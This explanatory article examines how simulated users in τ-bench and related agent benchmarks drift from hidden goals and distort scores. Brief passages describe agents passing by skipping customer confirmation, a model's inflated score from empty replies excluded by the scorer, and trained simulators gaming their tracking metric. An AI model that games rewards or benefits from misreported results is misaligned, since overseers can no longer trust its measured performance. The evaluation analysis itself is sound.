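# Goal drift and self-contradiction in simulated users with hidden goals

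## How a hidden goal is given to a simulated user, and how the agent is scored

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of a conversation, so that developers can test or train a dialogue system without recruiting people for every run. In current work the program is usually a large language model with a page of private instructions. It plays a customer talking to an agent, a second language model that can call tools, which are functions that do things such as look up an order, cancel a booking or send a refund. The private instructions are the simulated user's hidden goal, and they describe who the customer is, what they want, and what they will and will not accept. The agent never sees the instructions and has to learn this information by asking.

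Simulated users sometimes drop a request, agree to something their instructions rule out, or make up a fact, and the agent then works towards the wrong result. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* that the simulator's mistakes then appear as the assistant's errors.

### The τ-bench set-up

τ-bench comes from the company Sierra, and its name stands for tool-agent-user interaction. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, modelled two customer-service desks, one at an online shop and one at an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach it only through tools, seven of which change the data. It also gets a policy document with the rules of the business, for instance that it needs the customer's explicit yes before it changes anything.

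The original version used GPT-4 as the simulated user. GPT-4's prompt contains the hidden goal and the chat so far but not the agent's tool calls, so the prompt includes what happened to an order only if the agent reports it. The simulated user opens with a request. The benchmark then adds each agent message to the chat and samples a reply from the simulated user. The episode ends when the simulated user writes a stop marker, and the agent may take at most 30 actions.

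The agent's task reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1, so failing either one makes the reward 0. The first compares the final database with the single end state that the benchmark's designers worked out in advance. The second searches the agent's messages for the exact text of required information, such as a price.

The scheme is fast and needs no judge to read the conversation. It works only if every task has one right ending, so Yao and colleagues wrote each hidden goal to allow only one outcome under the policy. For the retail tasks, they ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent more than 40 times per task and reviewed the tasks with low success rates. This removes ambiguity from the instructions, but the simulated user may still not follow them. The expected ending depends on the goal as written, even if the simulated user says something different.

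The design is still in use. The current release, Sierra's *tau3-bench*, has 375 tasks in four domains: airline, retail, telecom and banking knowledge.

### One retail task, followed and then broken

In one task from the τ-bench paper, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, a customer in postcode 80217. Davis wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The instructions tell the user to raise both requests together. If only one is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear the savings for both. The instructions also set Davis's mood: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

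The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent cannot grant both of Davis's requests. In a conversation that follows the instructions, Davis might give a name and postcode and make both requests. The agent finds the order, explains that it can do only one, and calculates that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. Davis chooses the return. The agent reads back the details, Davis confirms them, and the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and Davis's credit card. The database now matches the expected state and both amounts appear in the agent's messages, so the task reward is 1.

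In a version of this conversation with one turn changed, the simulated user hears the two amounts and asks for the exchange. The request is fluent and polite, and the agent cannot know that it contradicts the hidden goal. The agent reads back the details, gets a yes, and makes the exchange, which uses up the order's one permitted change. If the simulated user then brings up the water bottle, the policy requires the agent to refuse. The final database contains an exchange where scoring requires a return, so the reward is 0 and the conversation is recorded as a failure, even though the agent made no mistake.

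Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 does not prove good conduct, since an agent could issue the return without the customer's confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state. In the broken conversation, an agent could earn that reward only by ignoring the customer and breaking the policy.

The agent can also lose the reward because the simulated user forgets part of its goal. Suppose the user asks to return the bottle but never mentions the pet bed or the chair. The agent processes the return correctly and the database is correct, but the agent never gives the figure 41.64, so the reward is again 0. An unusually forthcoming agent might have looked up cheaper pet beds unprompted, but it isn't a mistake not to.

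*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, includes a hidden goal for a customer called Ivan Hernandez. He wants to cancel an air purifier, or the whole order if that isn't possible, and have the refund put on a gift card. If he can't get a gift-card refund, he doesn't want to cancel anything. The policy sends refunds for cancelled orders to the original payment method. Suppose he paid by credit card and has no gift card on file. When the agent explains the policy, the simulated user should keep the order. If it replies "that's fine" instead, it authorises a cancellation that the agent cannot reverse. Simulated users do make this kind of mistake. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one that accepts store credit against its goal.

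### Drift, contradiction and ordinary human behaviour

Goal drift occurs when a simulated user departs from its hidden goal during a conversation, whether by forgetting part of the goal, reinterpreting it or replacing it. In an example from Teja and colleagues, the simulated user's goal is to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. When Monday is full, it asks for Friday instead of Tuesday.

A self-contradiction is a statement that conflicts with the hidden goal, with the facts the simulated user has, or with something it said earlier. Mehri and colleagues describe a simulated traveller that is told in its instructions that it does not have its credit card details, but invents a card when the booking requires one. A statement can be both goal drift and a self-contradiction, as Davis's request for the exchange is.

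Barres and colleagues call a simulated user's error critical if it prevents the task from being completed, for example because the user states an intent opposed to its goal or triggers an irreversible change. A benign error leaves the task completable. After a critical error, an agent that respects the policy can't pass. The forgotten pet bed is hard to classify, since a lucky agent could still have passed.

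Errors by the simulated user can raise the agent's score as well as lower it. In τ²-bench, the simulated user is instructed to reveal information progressively and wait for questions. If it reveals everything in its first message, an error called premature disclosure, the agent no longer has to find out what the customer needs. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ARGUS* that such shortcuts can lead an agent to succeed where it would otherwise have failed.

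A change of mind is not drift if the hidden goal includes it. In another τ²-bench task, Sophia Silva wants to book a flight for two, and to drop the second passenger if and only if the price exceeds $500. A simulated user that drops the passenger at $520 is following instructions, but one that does so at $480 has drifted. The agent sees the same sentence in both cases, so only someone who knows the hidden goal can tell them apart.

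A simulated user can also be realistically confused while keeping the same goal. Some telecom tasks in τ²-bench cast the user as a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms and worries about losing family photos. This makes the agent's work slower and harder, but the user still wants a working phone, and a patient agent can solve the problem. Yao and colleagues mention a milder case in their own runs, where the simulated user accepted the agent's recommended lamp without checking its features. They argue that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents have to cope with this.

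That argument holds for confusion but not for drift. If a real customer decides she would rather exchange an item than return it, a shop that gives her the exchange has served her well. The benchmark would still count this as a failure because the shop didn't carry out the return.

### Repeated trials and pass^k

A single run per task says little about reliability, so τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and succeeds in c of them, the estimate is

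pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The better-known pass@k asks only for one success in k attempts, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

A task with three successes in four attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75, a pass^2 of 0.5 (3/6), and a pass^4 of 0. If the one failure came from a simulated user that drifted, even a flawless agent scores 0 on that task at k = 4. If a fraction e of conversations is unwinnable at random, a perfect agent's pass^k is (1 − e)^k. For an illustrative e of 5%, that is 95% at k = 1 and about 66% at k = 8.

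Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then their best agent, solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but scored below 25% on pass^8. They took this as a sign of inconsistent agents, which surely explain much of the drop, but some of it may come from the simulated user. They ran the agent at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, and the simulated user at temperature 1, which makes its output vary. They varied the user's output deliberately, because an agent should cope with different wordings of the same request. However, this variation also means the simulated user can make a new mistake in each attempt, and pass^k doesn't distinguish the user's mistakes from the agent's.

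### Why a single call per turn invites drift

The usual simulated user has no memory apart from the chat. Mehri and colleagues write its reply at turn i as u_i = U(C_{i−1}), where U is the language model, with the goal in its prompt, and C_{i−1} is the conversation up to that point. In that one call, the model must recall the goal, work out from the transcript which parts are finished, check whether a condition such as "if the price is above $500" now applies, and write a short reply in character, for example as a tired customer. It repeats this work from scratch on the next turn.

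Zheng and colleagues attribute forgotten requests and conversations that end too early to this load. The agent's behavior also matters, because when an agent restates what it has just tried, the simulated user can read that in the transcript. Longer goals should make these problems worse. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) argues that the more sub-goals, or separate pieces of information, a task has, the more chances the simulated user has to omit or contradict one.

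Older simulated users were much less prone to this. Agenda-based users, which date from the 2000s, kept the customer's outstanding requests on an explicit stack and used hand-written rules to add or remove them. Language models produce far more natural and varied speech, but the usual set-up has no such stack.

Zheng and colleagues describe drift as inevitable under a single call, but measurements by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, suggest a milder problem. The researchers had three open-weight models play τ-bench customers and compared each model's word probabilities, turn by turn, with those of GPT-4.1 given the same goal and conversation. The gap settled within a fairly narrow band rather than continuing to grow, and reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 generally lowered it.

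This is good evidence against a runaway process, though GPT-4.1 is only a stand-in for faithful behaviour, and some of the gap may be due to style. It is less reassuring about scores, because one wrong "yes" is enough to ruin a conversation. For example, a simulated user with a steady 1% chance of a critical error per turn would still ruin about 14% of 15-turn conversations.

### What the designers of τ-bench reported

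Yao and colleagues wrote that a simulated user's hallucinations could make an episode fail "even if the agent is not at fault", and they tried to measure how often this happened. On the airline tasks, they compared four versions of the simulated user: a plain one, one that wrote out its reasoning before replying, one that redrafted until a second model call approved the reply, and one that revised its draft in response to such checks. They read 50 failed conversations from each version.

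They traced one failure in 50 to the simulated user for the plain and reasoning versions and two in 50 for the others, and concluded that the simulated user caused few of the failures. They separately read 40 failed retail conversations and attributed four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the user instructions, which they fixed, and the other 36 to the agent.

These samples are too small to show whether written reasoning made the simulated user more faithful, since one in 50 is compatible with a true share of around one in ten. In the same experiment, the agent's success rate ranged from 30% with the reasoning version of the simulated user to 41% with the revising version, even though the agent never changed. With 50 tasks and three trials each, chance could account for a good part of that difference. If the rest is real, the simulated user affected scores in ways that a search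 for outright errors did not pick up.

Sierra was less optimistic in its later paper, *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, which introduced τ²-bench. The paper describes the simulated users in many benchmarks as error-prone or unpredictable, which makes it hard to separate agent mistakes from noise in the simulation. By then, Barres and colleagues had checked whole conversations by hand, including successful ones, and found critical errors far more often than the first figures suggested.

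## The τ²-bench audit: how often the user makes a task impossible

The higher figures come from an audit in the τ²-bench paper itself. Barres and colleagues, a team from Sierra and the University of Toronto, collected conversations in which gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, played both the agent and the simulated user. The conversations covered the original benchmark's airline and retail customer service tasks and a new telecom help desk, where the customer's phone has stopped working.

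Two annotators read each conversation separately. They had the guidelines that every simulated user receives, the hidden goal for that conversation, descriptions of any tools the user could call, and the full record, including the agent's tool calls. For every user turn, they checked whether the user followed the guidelines, followed its hidden goal, used its tools correctly, and replied naturally and consistently with the conversation. Each error was then classed as critical or benign. The paper does not report how often the annotators agreed, which would have been useful because deciding that a task has become impossible takes some judgement.

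| Domain | Conversations | All errors | Critical errors | 95% interval for the critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) | 8% to 21% |
| Retail | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) | 6% to 24% |
| Telecom | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) | 2% to 16% |

Barres and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Those above are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions from small samples, calculated as if each error occurred in a different conversation. The airline interval is probably too narrow, because the domain has only 50 tasks. The 100 conversations must therefore include repeats, and a simulated user that makes an error on a task once may well do so again. If the repeats added no information, the interval would run from 6% to 25%.

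Telecom's lower overall error rate is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its lower critical error rate could be, since it is based on three errors in 50 conversations versus six in 50. Barres and colleagues wrote in the table's caption that no critical errors were reported in telecom. This is evidently a mistake, because the table lists three, the text gives the rate as 6%, and an appendix prints an example.

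### What the simulated users did

The most common errors in both older domains were breaches of the rules on turn-taking and conversation flow, which accounted for 11 of the 20 errors in retail and 19 of the 47 in airline. These were usually harmless. Another two errors in retail and 15 in airline were ungrounded references, where the simulated user made up or misstated a detail such as a payment method. Most of these were also harmless.

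Most of the critical errors came from missing constraints and early endings. A missing constraint is an instruction that the simulated user leaves out, such as asking for another version of a product when its preferred colour is unavailable. The annotators found 11 such omissions in the airline domain and four in retail. In one airline conversation, the user's hidden goal was to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable. The agent reported that one of the outbound flights had no economy seats left and offered to search for alternatives. The user accepted the offer and never asked for a human agent.

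Other errors occur when the simulated user ends the conversation before the agent can act. In one retail conversation, the agent asked the user to confirm the changes to an order. The user confirmed and wrote the stop marker in the same message, which closed the conversation before the agent could call the tool, so the order never changed. All eight telecom errors were of this type. In each, the user accepted an offer of a transfer to a human and wrote the marker for "I have been transferred" before the agent had made the transfer. These errors were critical only where the task required the transfer.

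These users still remembered what they wanted. The guidelines tell the simulated user to stop once its goal is satisfied, and it can't see the agent's tool calls, so after the final "yes" it has nothing left to say. A benchmark could probably prevent much of the damage by giving the agent one more turn after the marker. Goal drift needs a different remedy. The distinction matters for the telecom result because the annotators found no goal drift in those 50 conversations, although with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

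### Why the telecom user makes fewer mistakes

In the telecom domain, the customer's phone is a simulated device with its own database of settings. The simulated user has 15 tools that read the phone's state and 15 that change it. The agent can look up the customer's account and enable roaming on the line, but it can't operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through each step. Barres and colleagues call this dual control.

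One task begins with airplane mode on and the SIM card out of place. In the hidden goal, the user is John Smith, whose phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours and who will consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal. The agent asks him to check the connection, and the simulated user calls a tool and reports that airplane mode is on. He turns it off when asked, but there is still no signal. The agent then has him check and reseat the SIM card. The status bar changes to full signal, he thanks the agent, and the conversation ends. The scoring program checks only whether the phone now has service.

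The simulated user relies much less here on remembering its prompt. Ivan Hernandez, the retail customer with the air purifier, has to recall what he would accept if a gift-card refund were impossible, whereas John Smith can look at the phone. The guidelines forbid him to call a tool unless the agent has asked for it and tell him to refuse requests for several actions at once, so he doesn't have to plan. Whether he is satisfied depends on a screen reading, which he can check again at any time. Mistakes are also easier to undo, because a user who switches off the wrong setting can switch it back on, while a retail order allows only one exchange.

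Barres and colleagues credit this design for the lower error rate. The explanation is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the design's effect, because telecom goals also contain fewer preferences and if-then conditions. A direct test would give airline and retail customers similar tools, which they leave to future work.

Although the simulated user was more reliable in telecom, gpt-4.1 solved only 34% of the tasks there, against 74% in retail and 56% in airline. In a separate experiment, Barres and colleagues removed the simulated user and gave the agent all the tools, including those on the user's phone. gpt-4.1's success rate rose 18 points, to about 52%. A critical error rate of 6% would explain only about three of those points, so most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of guiding someone else through a repair.

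### How far critical errors lower the score

Suppose that critical errors occur in a fraction c of conversations, whichever agent is taking part, and that each one costs the agent the task reward. If the agent would succeed with probability s when the user makes no critical error, then

measured success = (1 − c) × s.

Dividing gpt-4.1's 74% in retail by 0.88 gives a true success rate of about 84%. Dividing its 56% in airline by 0.87 gives about 64%. Because the samples are small, the intervals in the table are wide, and they put the retail estimate between 78% and 97% and the airline estimate between 61% and 71%. In telecom, the correction only raises the rate from 34% to about 36%.

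Repeated trials magnify the effect. If user errors occur independently in each attempt, a perfect agent's pass^4, (1 − c)⁴, is about 0.60 in retail, 0.57 in airline and 0.78 in telecom. An agent with a pass^4 of 0.55 in retail would look unreliable, even though a perfect agent would score only slightly higher.

The formula also implies that the simulated user contributes to many recorded failures. In 100 retail conversations, gpt-4.1 fails 26, and 12 of those failures would contain a critical user error. In airline, 13 of 44 failures would, or about 30%. Yao and colleagues had blamed the simulated user for only one or two in 50 failed airline conversations. Chance can't explain that gap. The user model and the task texts had changed in the meantime, and so had the method. The earlier reviewers looked for the cause of a failure, while Barres and colleagues' annotators checked every user turn,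 whether or not the agent had also made a mistake.

The estimate of 84% assumes, among other things, that critical errors are spread evenly over the conversations the agent would have won and those it would have lost. They may not be, because hard tasks tend to have long, conditional goals, which give both the user and the agent more chances to go wrong. The true retail score for gpt-4.1 would still be 74% if every critical error fell on a conversation it would have lost anyway, and 86% if they all fell on conversations it would have won. For airline, the same limits are 56% and 69%.

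The calculation also assumes that the annotators' label is correct. In some tasks, the agent is supposed to refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, so it could pass even if the customer hung up early. The calculation ignores user errors that raise the score and assumes that the tasks themselves have no faults.

Clustering of critical errors in particular tasks matters most for pass^4. If each task has its own critical error rate c, and these rates average 12%, a perfect agent's pass^4 is the average of (1 − c)⁴ over all tasks. This is lowest, at 0.60, when every task has the same rate. If a quarter of the tasks had a rate of 48% and the others none, it would be 0.77. If 12% of tasks always went wrong and the rest never did, it would be 0.88, and it would stay there for any number of attempts. A perfect agent's success rate on a single attempt is 0.88 in all three cases.

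The user's errors probably cluster in certain tasks. Barres and colleagues ran both models at temperature 0, so repeated attempts at a task tend to follow similar paths, and a clause that the user overlooks once is easy to overlook again. The retail ceiling on pass^4 therefore probably lies between 0.60 and 0.88. Publishing the error labels for each task would make it possible to determine the ceiling.

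If c is the same for every agent, the errors shrink the gaps between agents' scores without changing their ranking. In retail, two agents with true success rates of 90% and 80% would score about 79% and 70%.

### Other audits, and why their rates differ

An older audit comes from Apple's *TOOLSANDBOX*, a benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated phone and GPT-4o plays its owner. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) annotated 1,032 conversations by hand and compared three ways of prompting the simulated user. With only the goal in its prompt, the user hallucinated in 12.4% of conversations and disobeyed an instruction in 6.2%. Adding a "knowledge boundary", which stated what the user knows and doesn't know and included part of the expected result, lowered these rates to 7.8% and 3.9%. Adding a few example dialogues as well lowered them to 7.0% and 0.8%.

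These figures cover errors of any severity, so the closest τ²-bench figures are the 40% and 47%, not the critical rates. The tasks were also simpler, and the annotators had no long list of turn-taking rules to check. τ²-bench kept the idea of a knowledge boundary, giving each hidden goal separate fields for what the customer knows and doesn't know.

Sierra ran the same kind of audit on a banking domain in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). Two annotators with customer-service experience labelled every user message in 194 conversations, two conversations for each of 97 tasks, with a mix of agents. Four conversations contained a critical error (2.1%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 5%), a rate well below those for airline and retail in 2025.

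The simulated user was now GPT-5.2, a stronger model, and its hidden goals now included explicit rules that tied its behaviour to events. For example, the user requests express delivery if the agent asks about shipping, and if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the user mentions that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The language model wrote freely only where no rule applied, which left it fewer decisions to make. No version changed only the model or only the rules, so it is unclear which change helped more. At a rate of 2.1%, user errors hardly affect the results. The best agent solved 25.5% of the tasks, and correcting for critical errors would add about half a percentage point.

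Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found an even lower error rate in *AppWorld-UL*, a benchmark where an agent handles errands across nine everyday apps. The simulated user gave four wrong answers out of 312, or 1.3%. This rate is per reply, so a conversation with ten user turns would have about a 12% chance of containing a wrong one, which matches the retail rate in τ²-bench. The two rates aren't equivalent, because a wrong reply in AppWorld-UL isn't necessarily critical. Still, the lower figure alone doesn't show that its simulated user is more reliable.

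The benchmark's main advantage is that its simulated user has very little to do. Chen and colleagues start from tasks that an agent could complete alone, then remove a piece of information or make part of the task impossible. They put the missing piece in a list of question-and-answer pairs. When the agent asks a question, the user decides whether it matches a pair on the list. If it does, the user gives the answer in its own words. Otherwise, it deflects with something like "Please decide it yourself". The user never opens the conversation or decides when the task is finished, so it can't end the conversation early. Most tasks need only one to three answers. At 2.5 answers per task, the average for the harder set, an error rate of 1.3% per reply would cause an error in about 3% of tasks.

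Such a user is less realistic because it can't bring up a second request or push back on a proposal. A low error rate in the user also doesn't make the agent's score independent of the user model. When Chen and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the user model, the agent's success rate was 39.2% with GPT-4.1, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. They regard this as stable, but the 5.3-point spread is larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and the best open model on their leaderboard.

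### The Japanese version: same user, different instructions

The clearest evidence that small details of the set-up matter comes from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the airline, retail and telecom tasks to Japanese, with Japanese names, airports and prices. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, simulated the user. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then read each failed trial and attributed the failure to the agent, the simulated user or the evaluation framework.

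In retail, the judge attributed failures to the simulated user in 15 to 37 of 342 trials, depending on the agent. In most of these, the user ended the conversation early. Yano and colleagues suspected the general guidelines, which they had translated into Japanese and which contain the user's only instructions on when to stop. They reran the retail tasks with the guidelines in English and an instruction to converse in Japanese, keeping the agents and task descriptions the same. User-caused failures fell by about half or more for all five agents tested. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, they fell from 36 to 12, and the agent's success rate rose from 82% to 89%.

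This experiment also bears on the assumption that c doesn't depend on the agent. With the Japanese guidelines, 36 failures were the user's fault when GLM-5.2 was the agent, but only 16 when the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, another strong open model. In ToolSandbox, by contrast, Lu and colleagues found total user error rates of about 8% with each of three agents, so the assumption may hold only in some benchmarks. Where it fails, one reason could be that the agent's wording affects when the simulated user treats the job as done.

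User errors also account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. In the run with Japanese guidelines, GLM-5.2 failed 63 retail trials as an agent. The judge attributed 36 of them to the user, so more than half of the failures had little to do with the agent. An agent can't succeed when a critical user error makes the task impossible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 99.4% of telecom trials on J-tau, so such errors must have been very rare in those conversations.

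That makes another of Yano and colleagues' results look odd. To choose their simulated user, they had GPT-5.6 Sol review whole conversations, including successful ones, for critical errors, meaning errors that affected the evaluation result. It found them in 18% to 24% of conversations with GLM-5.2 as the user, and in 42% to 52% with Qwen3-235B, an older model that some public leaderboards use as the simulated user.

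Yet across the three domains, the GLM-5.2 agent failed only 85 of 834 trials, or about 10%, while the judge reported critical errors in 24% of its conversations. Unless the two sets of conversations were very different, the agent passed over half of the conversations with reported critical errors. Some of those errors may have helped the agent, and the judge may have labeled minor errors critical. Either way, the share of conversations that a language model labels as having critical errors is a poor estimate of the share that were unwinnable.

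Human annotators could make the same mistake, though probably less often. Barres and colleagues don't report how many of their 22 critical errors came from conversations with a task reward of 0. If the agent passed despite some of these errors, the corrected scores of 84% and 64% are too high. Future audits could easily check this by counting the task rewards in conversations with critical errors.

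### Faulty tasks and faulty scoring

An agent can also fail because the task itself is wrong. The simulated user may follow its hidden goal perfectly, but the benchmark requires an ending that the goal or the policy rules out.

Barres and colleagues tried to remove such faults before they audited the user. For each task, reviewers ran a simulation, correcting passing mistakes by either side so the conversation could finish. They then looked for instructions that left out something necessary, gave too much away or allowed more than one correct result. In telecom, a program instead built the tasks by combining small faults, such as airplane mode being on, with their known repairs. It then checked that the repairs together solved the problem and that each one was necessary.

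Others have found many more faults in the older tasks. Princeton HAL, which runs a leaderboard, warns in its *Benchmark* listing that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require cancellations that the policy forbids, or rely on dates that have already passed. Princeton HAL now bases its main results on the other 26 tasks.

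Amazon researchers produced a corrected set, τ²-BenchVerified, alongside *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of where agents go wrong. *SABER* separates actions that change the database from those that only read it. Each additional mistake at a database-changing step cut the odds of success by up to 92% in airline tasks and up to 96% in retail tasks. Errors in the answer key and mistaken confirmations from the simulated user do their damage at these same steps.

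Sierra adopted many of Amazon's corrections in τ³-bench, which Barres says was released on 18 March 2026. It also adopted corrections from outside contributors, including Anthropic. The changes fix wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and tighten the scoring. Sierra's announcement doesn't give the number of corrected tasks.

Some errors remained after revision. Yano and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 three times on each airline and retail task, examined the tasks it failed at least twice, and repaired six of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks. In one airline task, the customer wanted a flight of at most three hours, including layovers, but the answer key contained a flight of seven and a half hours. Other tasks didn't specify which of several payment methods the customer preferred, so the agent's success depended on a lucky guess.

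A missing preference like this can easily be mistaken for a user error. If the agent asks which card to use and the hidden goal doesn't specify one, the simulated user has to say it doesn't know or invent a card. An annotator would record an invented card as an ungrounded reference, even though a better instruction would have prevented it. Some of the 15 ungrounded references in the airline audit may have started this way.

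A task with an impossible answer key fails in every trial, so it acts like a perfectly clustered user error. If 10% of tasks were impossible, neither pass^1 nor pass^4 could exceed 0.90. The faults that Yano and colleagues repaired were milder on average, since GLM-5.2 still passed 44% of its attempts at the uncorrected retail tasks. The repairs mostly helped strong agents. On the six airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 28% on the English originals to 78% on the repaired Japanese versions, even though it did about ten points worse in Japanese than in English on unmodified airline tasks. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B fell from 17% to zero. These figures are rough because each model made only 18 attempts.

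Yano and colleagues also found a scoring fault unrelated to the tasks or the user. When an agent repeatedly returned an empty or malformed reply, the benchmark treated this as a technical error and left the trial out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted those trials as failures, its score fell to 28.7%.

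## Which parts of a goal get lost, and whether tracking them helps

Barres and colleagues sorted the simulated user's errors by whether they ruined the task, while Mehri and colleagues sorted them by what had happened to the goal. Mehri's team picked about 50 conversations at random in which two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, played the user. The goals came from τ-bench and from MultiWOZ, an older collection of dialogues about hotels, restaurants and trains.

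| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | The goal is to return one item and exchange another, but the user asks to return both |
| Contradiction | 23% | The user has no credit card details, but invents a card when the booking needs one |
| Wrongful termination | 21% | The user leaves before the agent has replied, or carries on until the conversation hits its limit |
| Poor length management | 12% | The user has several flights to book and runs out of turns before the last one |
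| Misprioritisation | 11% | The user keeps pressing for something the agent can't do and never gets to its other requests |

These percentages are shares of the failures, and Mehri and colleagues don't report how many conversations contained a failure. Confusion and contradiction, 56% of the failures, change what the user asks for or claims to know. Most of the rest are timing failures, in which the user leaves too soon or runs out of turns but may still know what it wants. The cap on conversation length made timing failures more likely. Stronger models probably fail in different proportions, though early endings were also common among gpt-4.1's critical errors in the τ²-bench audit.

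### A checklist for the goal

Mehri and colleagues' remedy, User Goal State Tracking (UGST), keeps a checklist of the goal and updates it as the conversation goes on. GPT-4o first splits the goal into components of five kinds. For Mei Davis, the retail customer with the water bottle, the split might look like this:

- User profile (facts and mood): lives in postcode 80217, is in debt and sad
- User policy (rules for the whole conversation): be very brief
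- Task objectives: return the bottle; exchange the pet bed and the office chair
- Requirement (a condition on an objective): exchange them for the cheapest versions
- Preference: if only one request is possible, take whichever saves more

After every turn, another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, rereads the conversation and updates the status of each component separately. Profile and policy components start as "aligned", and a single breach makes them "misaligned" permanently. A preference starts as "misaligned" and becomes "aligned" once the user expresses it. Objectives and requirements start as "incomplete" and can move to "attempted" or "complete". "Attempted" means the user made a proper effort but the agent or the system prevented completion. It counts as a success, so the agent's failures don't lower the user's score.

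The rule for preferences looks too lenient. If Davis says that the larger saving matters most but then asks for the exchange anyway, the checklist could still mark the preference as aligned because Davis expressed it, even though the conversation has already failed.

Mehri and colleagues use the checklist in three stages. The first is steering, in which the user model receives the latest goal state, S, before it writes each reply. The reply u_i, usually U(C_{i−1}), where C is the conversation so far, becomes U(C_{i−1}, S_{i−1}). Steering takes a lot of computation because the tracking model has to judge every component on every turn.

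Fine-tuning removes that overhead. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B produced 1,000 conversations in which it wrote out its reasoning about the goal before each reply. The two small models then trained on these conversations so that they would reason the same way without the checklist.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The small models generate several replies to the same conversation, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The reward for a reply is

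R = 0.5 × (number of the five kinds of component that the reply respects or advances),

so the maximum is 2.5.

### How much the checklist helped

Mehri and colleagues tested the users on 50 airline goals, 115 retail goals and 150 MultiWOZ goals that they had made harder by adding impossible and conditional requests. GPT-4o mini played the agent. A user's score is the share of components with a successful status at the end of the conversation, averaged over the five kinds of component.

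Without the checklist, five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had failure rates of roughly 10% to 40%. On the τ-bench goals, every model completed or attempted 94% or more of its task objectives, the main requests in its goal. The models did worst on policies, following only 37% to 66% of them.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. One slip makes a policy permanently misaligned, so a user with a 92% chance of following a policy on each turn would break it in more than half of ten-turn conversations. How much a slip damages the agent's score depends on the policy. Forgetting to be brief does little harm, but a user that forgets to "always go with the cheapest option" may buy the wrong ticket.

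Steering raised the average score by up to 5.4 points, fine-tuning by up to 11.0 and reinforcement learning by up to 14.1. The two larger gains both come from Qwen-2.5-7B on the MultiWOZ goals, where it started at only 61.3%. The same model barely improved on the retail goals, going from 82.0% to 79.7% after fine-tuning and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. It improved more on the airline goals, which the training data didn't include, rising from 82.7% to 91.5%. Steering also made some simulated users worse, including Gemma-3-27B, which fell from 83.0% to 73.9% on MultiWOZ.

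Mehri and colleagues also tried repeating the goal before each reply without tracking progress. Across the five models and three sets of goals, their figures average 81.4% with no help, 82.8% with the repeated goal and 82.7% with the full checklist. Three of the models did slightly better with the checklist on every set, but Gemma's poor result on MultiWOZ cancelled this out. Most of the benefit of steering may therefore come from reminding the model of its goal, which takes much less work than tracking. Dongre and colleagues' finding that reminders reduced drift supports this.

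Ten graduate-level annotators checked the method by tracking 30 conversations themselves. They agreed with the tracking model on 85.7% of statuses overall but only 72.7% for policies, so the policy scores, which were the lowest, are also the least certain. GPT-4o's splitting of goals into components was more reliable than the tracking. About 98% of the components it listed were correct, and it found about 96% of those it should have listed.

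A harder problem is that Mehri and colleagues use the same tracking procedure to steer the simulated users, reward them during training and then grade them. Users trained this way may partly learn whatever raises their tracking score. Mehri and colleagues also didn't measure whether the agent's score changed when users kept to their goals more faithfully.

Later systems keep similar records. With Teja and colleagues' ReUST prompt, the simulated user notes what it has tried and what comes next. The tracker in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) has a separate status for the user's own errors.

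### ARGUS: the goal as a stack

Zheng and colleagues argue that having a model rewrite a description of the goal's progress every turn itself contributes to drift. Their system, ARGUS, from October 2026, uses an explicit stack, as older agenda-based simulated users did, but lets a language model make the decisions.

Before the conversation, GPT-5.1 converts the written goal into a profile and a list of tasks. Each task describes what the customer ideally wants, and any fallback goes in a separate field with a trigger and an instruction. Another model call compares the result with the original text and returns it for correction if necessary, up to five times. The tasks then go onto the stack, with the first one to handle on top.

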